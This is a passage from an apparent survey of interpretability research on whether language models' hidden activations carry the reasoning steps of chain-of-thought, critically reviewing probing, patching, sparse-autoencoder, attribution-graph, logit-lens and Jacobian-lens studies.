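The probes so far learn to predict an answer from an activation. A researcher can instead train a probe to predict the effect of patching an activation into another run. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They ran each question once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt for only the answer (the direct run). They then patched the activation at each token of the written reasoning into the direct run, replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the direct run then gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of activations were recovering for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

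Mehrafarin and Konstas then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation alone. They tested it only on questions held out from training, since activations from the same chain resemble each other. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one. The average was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Activations early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well using only information about an activation's position. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and the averages fell to 0.55 and 0.53.

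This label is closer to a causal one because it records the result of an intervention. But the probe's prediction is still an association, and the intervention takes place in a different run. An activation can produce the right answer in that run without affecting the final answer in its original chain.

The label also mixes several things. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, only 19% of Llama's activations were recovering, although random answers would be right about half the time. Many of the patched runs probably gave no readable answer, which counted as a failure, so the probe may partly detect whether an activation leads to any answer. The next-word problem also affects the label, because an activation from just before the chain states its answer will tend to make the direct run state it too. The position control doesn't remove this effect, since chains reach their answers at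 different positions.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also averaged each question's recovering activations, subtracted half the average of its failed ones, and rotated the direct run's activation to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% they reached with written reasoning. But the researchers selected the activations by checking them against the correct answer, with around 200 attempts per question, so the direction may carry that answer into the run. The gains therefore don't show that the models had the answers all along. Directions averaged over a whole task gave 46% and 50%, no better than the direct prompt, and a model trained to predict the direction from the prompt did not help either.

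### When the steps of a calculation become readable

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used small arithmetic problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Unlike multiple-choice questions, these problems have intermediate values to follow. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to restate the equations, write B = 5, substitute it to get A = 1 + 5, and finish with A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, and tested the probes only on sums that did not appear in the training data.

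Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time and the best probe for B 50.5%. Accuracy for both reached 100% during the written reasoning. For both A and B, it first passed 90% in the equation where the model wrote that value. All nine models in the study showed this order. This fits the contrast between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*, since the models have to calculate the answers to these problems and can't recall them.

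But the timing doesn't show whether the model is working out the 5 or preparing to write it, because both would happen just before the 5 appears. Kudo and colleagues added a variable C that the answer did not need, and no probe for C exceeded 43.7% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that the model skips unnecessary calculations. But the model never writes C's value, so a probe that detected only upcoming digits would also fail on C. Before the reasoning began, probes for B reached 47.7%, hardly better than for C, although the answer depended on B.

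Kudo and colleagues also patched in activations from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the written text fixed and checked whether the next value changed to the other problem's value. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the equation B = 2 + 3 in the problem statement had almost no effect on the 5 the model later wrote, even though probes could partly read B there. Patching the model's own restatement of that equation did change the 5. Once the model had written B = 5, the substitution A = 1 + 5 depended on B = 5 and no longer on B = 2 + 3, which suggests that the model looked up the written value rather than adding 2 and 3 again. In models outside the Qwen family, the problem statement had a weak effect on the written 5.

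These results support the view that the models use their written steps on such problems. But the patches replaced everything at the chosen positions, including the digits, so they don't isolate the effect of B's value. Qwen2.5-7B also doesn't strictly need the steps, since it was still right 77.8% of the time when it had to give A immediately.

The study also found reasoning failures in which Llama3.2-3B wrote the wrong value for B. In many of these cases, the probe had read the correct value a few tokens earlier. In one, B was 4 and the model wrote 0. The model may have computed the right value and then lost it, but Kudo and colleagues did not patch the correct value back in to see whether that repaired the answer.

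### Separating a decision from a readable answer

To show that a model has settled on an answer, a probe must predict that answer even at points where the next word is linked to a different one. For example, if the model is about to discuss C but will eventually choose B, the probe should output B. If it outputs C, it is detecting the next word rather than the model's final answer.

The probe also has to predict the model's answer better than a text-only baseline that is given the question and the reasoning so far, may solve the question itself, and is trained on the same examples as the probe. Both need testing on questions and chains of thought outside those examples. Questions the model gets wrong are especially useful, because knowing the right answer doesn't help the baseline predict the model's mistake. If the probe does no better than the baseline, the activations have added nothing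 to what can be predicted from the question and the text.

Finally, an intervention at the same position has to agree with the probe. The researcher could edit the activations so that the probe's output changes from B to D, then let the model continue freely. If the model had settled on B and the probe detects that decision, the final answer should change to D. If the answer stays at B, the edit may have failed, so the researcher also needs a case where the edit is known to work. Han and colleagues ran such a check on their puzzles by editing activations where the model was about to write its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, and they drew no conclusion from the method.

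They then replaced the whole layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when nothing was swapped. This agrees with their probe results, since probes at these points could predict the next name but could barely predict the final answer. The test was exploratory and covered one layer, and the model could still have held its answer at other positions or worked it out later. Neither they nor Boppana and colleagues tested whether changing what the probes read changes the final answer on the easy questions where probes do predict it early.

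## Sparse features: does a "reasoning feature" track reasoning or its vocabulary?

A linear probe can only look for a quantity that a researcher has already chosen and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The researcher then works out what each feature responds to. If a feature tracked reasoning itself, she could look for the point in a failed solution where it switches off. Many features respond strongly to reasoning text, but it is much harder to show that they respond to more than the words in that text.

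### How researchers find a "reasoning feature"

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns an activation a into a list of feature values f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation â of the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction the feature adds to the approximation when it is active. Training minimises

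‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use all its features at once, and there would be little reason to expect any single one to mean something. Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the K largest feature values.

Nothing in this objective concerns reasoning. To find "reasoning features", researchers run the model on reasoning text, such as worked solutions, and on other text, such as web pages. They pick the features whose activity differs most between the two. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference in mean activity divided by the pooled standard deviation.

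Worked solutions differ from web pages in many ways besides reasoning, though. They are full of words like "let", "but" and "wait", and often contain mathematics. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) similarly contrasted two classes of examples separated by a reward signal. One of the features that best distinguished the classes fired on "think", "formula", "remember" and "must", and on some common function words. The paper does not claim that this feature causes reasoning.

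### Moving features between runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested whether such features affect the answer in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026). They gave school maths problems to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The chain-of-thought prompt put three worked solutions before the problem, and the plain prompt contained only the problem. They encoded the layer-2 activation at the last token of each prompt as sparse features and chose the K features that differed most between the two runs. They copied the values of those features from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run, decoded the result and let the model continue. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

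In Pythia-2.8B, copying two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2 in one setting, which multiplies its probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. Copying more features added little. In Pythia-70M, the same procedure did not reliably raise the probability and often lowered it. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces causally effective features only in sufficiently large models, although two models are limited evidence for that.

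Their own control makes the result harder to interpret. In the larger model, copying K random features often worked better than copying the K selected ones. In one example, the model's confidence rose from 1.2 to 4.3. They take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many features. If so, the experiment gives no reason to call any particular feature a reasoning feature.

The gain may also have little to do with reasoning, because Chen and colleagues took the activations before the model had written anything about the problem. The worked solutions also show what an answer looks like, so the copied features might make a number more likely without helping to calculate it. In addition, each prompt type had its own separately trained autoencoder, so feature 7 in one need not correspond to feature 7 in the other. Unless the two sets line up, copying values across mixes unrelated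 features. A useful control would pass the plain activation through its autoencoder without swapping any features, to measure the effect of re-encoding alone.

Chen and colleagues also offer two signs that the larger model's features were more interpretable with chain-of-thought prompts. A language model described each feature, and they measured how well the descriptions predicted the feature's activity. The average correlation was 0.056 with chain-of-thought prompts and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant, but even with chain-of-thought prompts the descriptions predicted almost nothing. Activations were also sparser with these prompts, which Chen and colleagues read as a sign of more organised computation. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that last-layer activations become sparser as problems get harder. That result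 concerns a different layer, but it is a reason not to treat sparsity as a sign of better reasoning.

### A few inserted words are often enough

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to prove such features wrong. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
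- It does not respond to ordinary text that merely contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect failures. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as "wait", that has its own direction in the activations, while the content of the reasoning varies and is spread over m other directions. If the autoencoder has one feature for each direction and all the directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty shrinks every feature value by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than that to zero. The cue's value then shrinks only a little, but the content is divided into many small values, most of which become zero.

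For example, let the cue and the content each have a total strength of 1, with m = 100 and λ = 0.4. The cue's value falls from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length survives. The content's values are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, and only about 1.2% of its squared length survives. In general, for content of strength b, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives is at most

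b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b).

This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. But the argument assumes that the content has no stable directions. If reasoning partly consists of recurring operations, such as carrying a digit, each could have a stable direction and survive as the cue does. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, and it doesn't describe how real autoencoders train.

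For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest d. They found the words that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into 64-token pieces of web text, and measured how much the feature's activity rose. They report that between 45% and 90% of the features responded across 22 configurations, but that range covers only the 14 configurations in the main experiments. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%.

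"Responded" is a generous category, however, covering any statistically significant rise with a d of at least 0.2 under whichever of eight insertion methods worked best. If only large effects count (a d of at least 0.8), the range is 23% to 66% in the main experiments and at most 8% in two older Gemma 2 models. In the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues report absolute values, inserting words raised mean activity from 417 to 550, almost the 558 they measured on reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

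The comparison text had nothing inserted, so some of the rise might come from disturbing the text with any out-of-place words. In the same configuration, the most effective method for about 70% of the features was to put the words at the beginning. Inserting random words there would have been an easy way to check for this effect. The insertion test shows that a word like "wait" is enough to activate a feature, which violates the second criterion, but the same feature could also respond to a real change of plan.

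### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then took features from the main experiments and tested 248 that the inserted words had not activated. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that activated the feature above half its maximum on reasoning text, and paraphrases of reasoning text that kept it below a twentieth of that maximum. It had up to ten rounds per feature, with five attempts at each kind per round. None of the 248 features passed.

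Some of the published counterexamples are convincing. One feature was active on text where the writer says that Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and that "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". It was not active on a paraphrase that contained the same subtraction without the first-person planning, so it seems to detect a way of writing.

Other counterexamples are weaker. A different feature was active on a plan to multiply 63 by 400 by first multiplying by 4 and then by 100. The paraphrase replaced this calculation with a general remark that patterns like powers of ten make large multiplications simpler, so a feature that tracked the calculation should have switched off. The same feature was also active on a plan for packing china by wrapping the plates separately and then the cups. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning, but it is a plan with ordered steps.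 A feature for breaking a task into parts would fail their test, even though it would be useful for studying reasoning.

The criteria are therefore too strict for deciding whether a feature has anything to do with reasoning. They are reasonable for testing the claim that a feature tracks reasoning and nothing else, which is how Ma and colleagues use them. But a search that stops at three counterexamples of each kind doesn't measure how often a feature fails on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also had no known genuine reasoning feature to test with the same search, so nobody knows whether any feature could pass it.

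They added a small steering experiment, in which they pushed Gemma-3-12B's activations along a feature's direction by twice the feature's maximum value:

| Accuracy on | No push | Push along feature 1053 | Push along feature 0 | Push along feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes minimal, but a drop of 24 points seems large. Even so, the drop is not evidence of a reasoning feature. Random guessing on GPQA-Diamond gives 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the push often left the model unable to give a usable answer. Without a comparison to a push of the same size in a random direction, we can't tell whether the effect is specific to these features.

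### Is a single feature the right unit?

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, none of which would pass the test alone. Their data offer some support for this. When they selected features separately on hard maths problems and on general questions, the two lists of 100 features had between 11 and 32 in common. "Reasoning" may be too broad a category for any one feature to match.

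Whether a feature tracks reasoning or vocabulary may also depend on the length of text it describes. Most autoencoders encode one token at a time, which favours features for individual words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them, and looked for features for narrower categories such as backtracking. Their best feature detected 66% of passages that described a change of plan without cue words like "wait", while features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%.

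The comparison favours the new method because the rewritten passages were written to avoid the words that had activated the token-level features. Another language model also wrote all the passages. Still, the 66% result is evidence that a feature can detect backtracking without its usual vocabulary. The model only read these passages, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the feature has any effect when the model itself backtracks.

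### Tracing influence from feature to feature

Attribution graphs are instead meant to identify which features led to the next word on one prompt. The features usually come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

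To build a graph, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and add an error term for the difference between the transcoders' outputs and the MLPs'. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, this replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt the researchers calculated the errors for. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times its decoder direction, multiplied by the gradient of the second feature's input. Finally, they prune the weakest features and connections to make the graph readable.

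The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

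This is much better evidence than a feature that activates on reasoning text, because the graph predicted which wrong answer would follow from changing the content of a reasoning step. But Sacramento is also the right answer to the Oakland prompt, so the California features taken from it might carry some information about the capital as well as the state. Taking the features from a prompt about California's largest city would test this. If the answer were still "Sacramento", the features would have supplied the state and the model would have computed the capital.

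### How much the graphs leave out

Error terms make the replacement model exact, but nobody can interpret them, so researchers report two scores for how much influence does not depend on them. Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error term.

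*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared transcoders across 100 prompts and found completeness of about 0.9 but replacement scores of only 0.58 to 0.62. The replacement score is lower because small gaps accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step comes from interpretable sources, a path of five steps keeps 0.9⁵, or about 59%. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports better scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement.

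Pruning can remove even more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in one set of feature circuits, those small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full behaviour when average values replace everything outside it. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

The fixed attention patterns make failures especially hard to explain. If a model retrieves the wrong intermediate value from earlier in its text, the error may be in which position an attention head attended to. The graph can show what information the head moved, but not why it attended to that position.

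A high score also doesn't mean that the features are the model's own units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. In late layers, these made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. When they retrained transcoders from different random weights, the features that reappeared were mostly those that matched neurons. Much of the rest of a graph could therefore look different with another transcoder for the same model.

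### What a feature has to do to count as reasoning

A backtracking feature, for example, should be active on most passages in which the writer drops a plan, whatever the wording, and inactive on passages that use "wait" and "actually" for other purposes. The researcher should measure how often the feature does this on many new passages written by someone who does not know which feature is being tested. Another reader should check that each paraphrase still contains the reasoning. If the feature responds to the cue words alone as often as to real changes of plan, it tracks vocabulary.

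The feature must also change what the model works out. In the arithmetic procedure with x = 6 and y = 3, suppose the model has written S4 = 9 − 3 = 7. Activating a real error-checking feature at that point should make the model redo the subtraction, write 6 and finish with 12. If the model writes "wait, let me check" and carries on with 7, the feature controls the style. Suppressing the feature should also make the model miss more of the slips it normally catches.

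These effects have to be larger than those the researcher gets from ordinary neurons selected in the same way and from random directions of the same length. When she changes a group of features, she should compare the effect with that of changing random groups of the same size from the same layers, a control that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses for attribution graphs. If changing the random groups corrects S4 just as often, the corrections are not evidence that the selected features are the model's error check.

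## Reading unspoken steps as words: two-step questions and silent reasoning

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider", which makes such questions a good test of silent reasoning. A method that only detects the next word would find "8", not "spider". A researcher can also replace "spider" with "ant" in the hidden step. If the model relies on that step, its answer should change to 6.

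A right answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. Webs and eight legs may appear together so often in the training text that the model goes straight from the question to the answer, just as Anthropic's attribution graph contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin. A researcher therefore has to find the linking entity, the spider, inside the model. This doesn't require training a probe, because a language model already has a component that turns vectors into words.

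### The logit lens

To score the tokens in its vocabulary, the model rescales its final vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

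If "spider" ranks near the top at a middle layer, the activation there already resembles one that would make the model write "spider".

The formula assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same words. This is roughly true of late layers, since each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, but readouts from early layers are often meaningless. The lens can also miss anything that isn't a single token, such as a name the model splits into several pieces. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the word the model is about to write, so readouts there are of little use for identifying earlier steps.

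### When the linking entity is present and the answer is wrong

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the logit lens on a small model whose training data they controlled completely. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation, and on 273,600 two-step questions. They left 2,000 of the facts out of the questions, so the model learned those facts only on their own.

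After long training, the model correctly answered all new questions that combined facts from the training questions. When only the first step used one of the 2,000 left-out facts, accuracy also rose, but later and less fully. When the second step used one, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model had learned both facts.

Each question consists of a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation. By layer 5, the logit lens showed the entity linking the two relations with high probability at the position of the first relation. The probability of the final answer rose only after that layer, at the position of the second relation. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 activation with one from a different fact that leads to the same linking entity. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, whereas random noise in the same place lowered accuracy.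 The activation therefore affects the answer, and later layers can use it regardless of which fact it came from. Swapping in a different entity would be a sharper test because the model's answer should then change to match that entity.

The first step probably doesn't cause the failures, since it is no different in the questions the model gets right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failures arise in the upper layers. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up a second fact from the activation at layer 5, which they were never trained to do with the left-out facts.

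The best evidence for this explanation is that it led to two repairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up the left-out facts from activations, without showing them any two-step questions that used those facts, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. They also trained a looped model, which passes its activations through the same four layers twice, so those layers look up both facts. It answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second step used a left-out fact, and 84% when both did. But looping changes the whole network, so it may help for other reasons.

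Larger models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. The test prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those other three was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. With no other text in the prompt, every type of model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of chance. Those transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

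The models failed to follow the link, though they could find a year in the prompt. When the prompt gave the person's own birth year without background text, all the models were at least 99% accurate. But these scores come from models trained only on general text, and they don't show whether the linking person was present in the activations.

### The Jacobian lens

Commercial models do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered almost all of a set of two-step factual questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study by its developer, Anthropic. To read the silent step, the researchers measured how each layer's activations affect later output, rather than assuming all layers use the same directions.

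A tiny change to the activation at one position passes through the remaining layers and alters the last-layer activations at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each entry of the last-layer vector changes for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it on 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. For each layer ℓ, they averaged it over the prompts, over all starting positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

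J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens. Averaging over prompts picks out directions that tend to make the model output "spider", immediately or later, across many contexts. On a single prompt, a direction might make "spider" more likely for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

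Gurnee and colleagues call each row of W_U J_ℓ a J-lens vector, and each one is the direction for a single token. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so these vectors may span the whole activation space. The "J-space" is therefore defined more narrowly, as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

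Unlike a trained probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, and its directions come from effects on the model's output. But those effects are measured for tiny changes and averaged over other prompts, so when the lens reads out "spider" on a particular prompt, that doesn't show that the model uses it there.

The Jacobian lens also differs from the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to reproduce the model's final output. That training rewards anticipating the answer, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate step. However, the Jacobian lens covers only single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

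In later layers, the readout can show a calculation in progress. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42, then the answer, 49. Gurnee and colleagues report that patching showed the same layers mattered for the calculation.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses a silent step, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two J-lens vectors. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector. After the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. In symbols, if V holds the two vectors as columns and V† is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V†h, and the new activation is

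h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

They made this swap at every token position, and Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the linking entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that merely damaged the model's processing would rarely produce exactly that answer. When the swap failed, the model may have reached the answer by another route, or the J-lens vector may have captured only part of the linking entity.

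The "spider" vector might also contain a little of "8", so the swap could change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the linking entity with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. Swaps of the entity took effect about 17% earlier, as one would expect if the model finds the entity first and uses it to compute the answer. They compared only successful swaps, so the result can't explain the swaps that failed.

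A related experiment used one swap for several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked badly, mostly because the original number was only weakly present in the readout. The prompts named the country, so the experiment tests whether different computations can use the same concept, not whether the model infers the concept silently.

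Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They constructed a vector for each linking entity without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the entity in different ways and subtracting the average for all entities. The J-space part of this vector accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping only that part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping only the rest. The latter rate fell to 6% when they held the entity's J-space coordinates at their original values.

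They conclude that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the new entity into the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original entity in place, which could by itself shift the answer back toward the original. Some of the J-space's advantage is also built in, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output.

### Readable words that a task does not use

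A word can appear in the readout without affecting the task, as with the decodable quotient in the base-digit networks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the accompanying question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when that was the task, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks.

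The swap did not change the passage's positions, so the model could have used information from them to continue in Spanish. The result shows that the continuation did not depend on the word at the question's positions, but the word might still matter at other positions.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Performance hardly dropped on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but on translation, summarisation and analogies it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps, which fits the idea that the text works as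 a scratchpad.

The results only partly fit Gurnee and colleagues' interpretation that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. Performance also fell below Haiku's level on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall of facts. The tasks where performance held up mostly ask the model to choose an option or copy from the text, while many of those where it dropped require words the prompt doesn't supply. Removing these vectors may therefore partly interfere with finding the right words, even in tasks without several steps.

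Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) links to open code and a demonstration on models that anyone can download. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the simpler logit lens on one such model, DeepSeek V3, using questions that require adding two recalled numbers. Both lenses found each number most clearly at the same layer and position, and their accuracies were within two points of each other. The Jacobian lens therefore works on another developer's model, but it had no clear advantage there. This is only a partial replication because it did not repeat the swaps or the removals, and it is not fully independent because Marks works at Anthropic. In a separate post, Brauer argued against targeting the final layer by default, which the original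 version of the Jacobian lens does.

### Computing over a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues were mainly interested in filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots reveal nothing about the reasoning to someone reading them, but the model computes activations at every dot. Later positions can use what earlier ones computed, so the dots let the model do more computation before it answers.

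Some models benefit from filler without special training. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another large open model, from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on questions that add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24% on these, and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help. Brauer and colleagues also cite a result by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which three-step factual questions remained hard for Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the leading commercial models. Without written reasoning, it answered 18% correctly, or 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

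In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first fact of an addition in the first few dots and the second fact further along. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were still readable but the correct sum was absent. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts and failed to add them. Finding both facts suggests that retrieval worked. The missing sum is weaker evidence that the addition failed, because the lens at that point mostly shows the number the model is about to write, which in these cases was the wrong one.

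Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depends on the activations at the dots. For example, one question requires adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, 35, to get 128. They replaced the keys and values that attention reads at the dots with those from a question that also adds 93 but uses a different fact. If the model relied entirely on the fact stored there, it should give the other question's answer. With 100 dots, that answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible outputs, but the model gave it only 13% of the time.

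On systems of equations, the same procedure changed the answer in 35% of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changed answers were wrong for both questions. The original question remained in the prompt, so the model could still read the original numbers. The dots contain information that affects the answer, but these swaps are much less decisive than the one that changed 8 legs to 6.

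In an experiment with two recalled facts, most of the effect of replacing the dots' contents came from the 12 positions where the lens could most often read the first fact. Replacing the contents of all the dots moved the other question's answer up by 70 ranks. Replacing only those 12 positions moved it up by 65 ranks, while replacing only the other 41 moved it up by 12.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden numbers without knowing what to look for. They gave the 50 tokens that stood out most in the readouts to another language model, which guessed what the computation was about. Across models and tasks, its best accuracy was between 82% and 94%. Some of these guesses probably relied on information from outside the readout. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, accuracy was 82%, and it was still 39% after the researchers replaced both numbers in the list with random ones.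 The guessing model may have worked out the original numbers from the names of elements that remained in the list. For the systems of equations, which offered no such clues, the lens alone ranked the hidden value among its top two numbers in 82% of cases.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

Some experimental models replace the written chain of thought with a fixed number of vectors. One method, Coconut, feeds the model's last-layer activation back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Another, CODI, trains the model to reproduce the activation that written reasoning would have produced just before the answer.

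In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer CODI model on arithmetic with a known sequence of intermediate values. Each step multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 3, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second gives the answer, 5 × 3 + 1 = 16.

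Using the logit lens, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value at all six vector steps. They then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and patched in activations from the original run. Patching the marker just before the vector steps restored the answer completely in the best case. Patching the first vector step restored about 80% of answers, and patching the second restored about 70%. Patching any later step restored none, although the value was still readable there.

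The model may still use the later copies. When Liang and Pan let the answer read only one of these positions, any one of the first four vector steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The model seems to keep several copies, so correcting one may not help while the others hold the wrong value.

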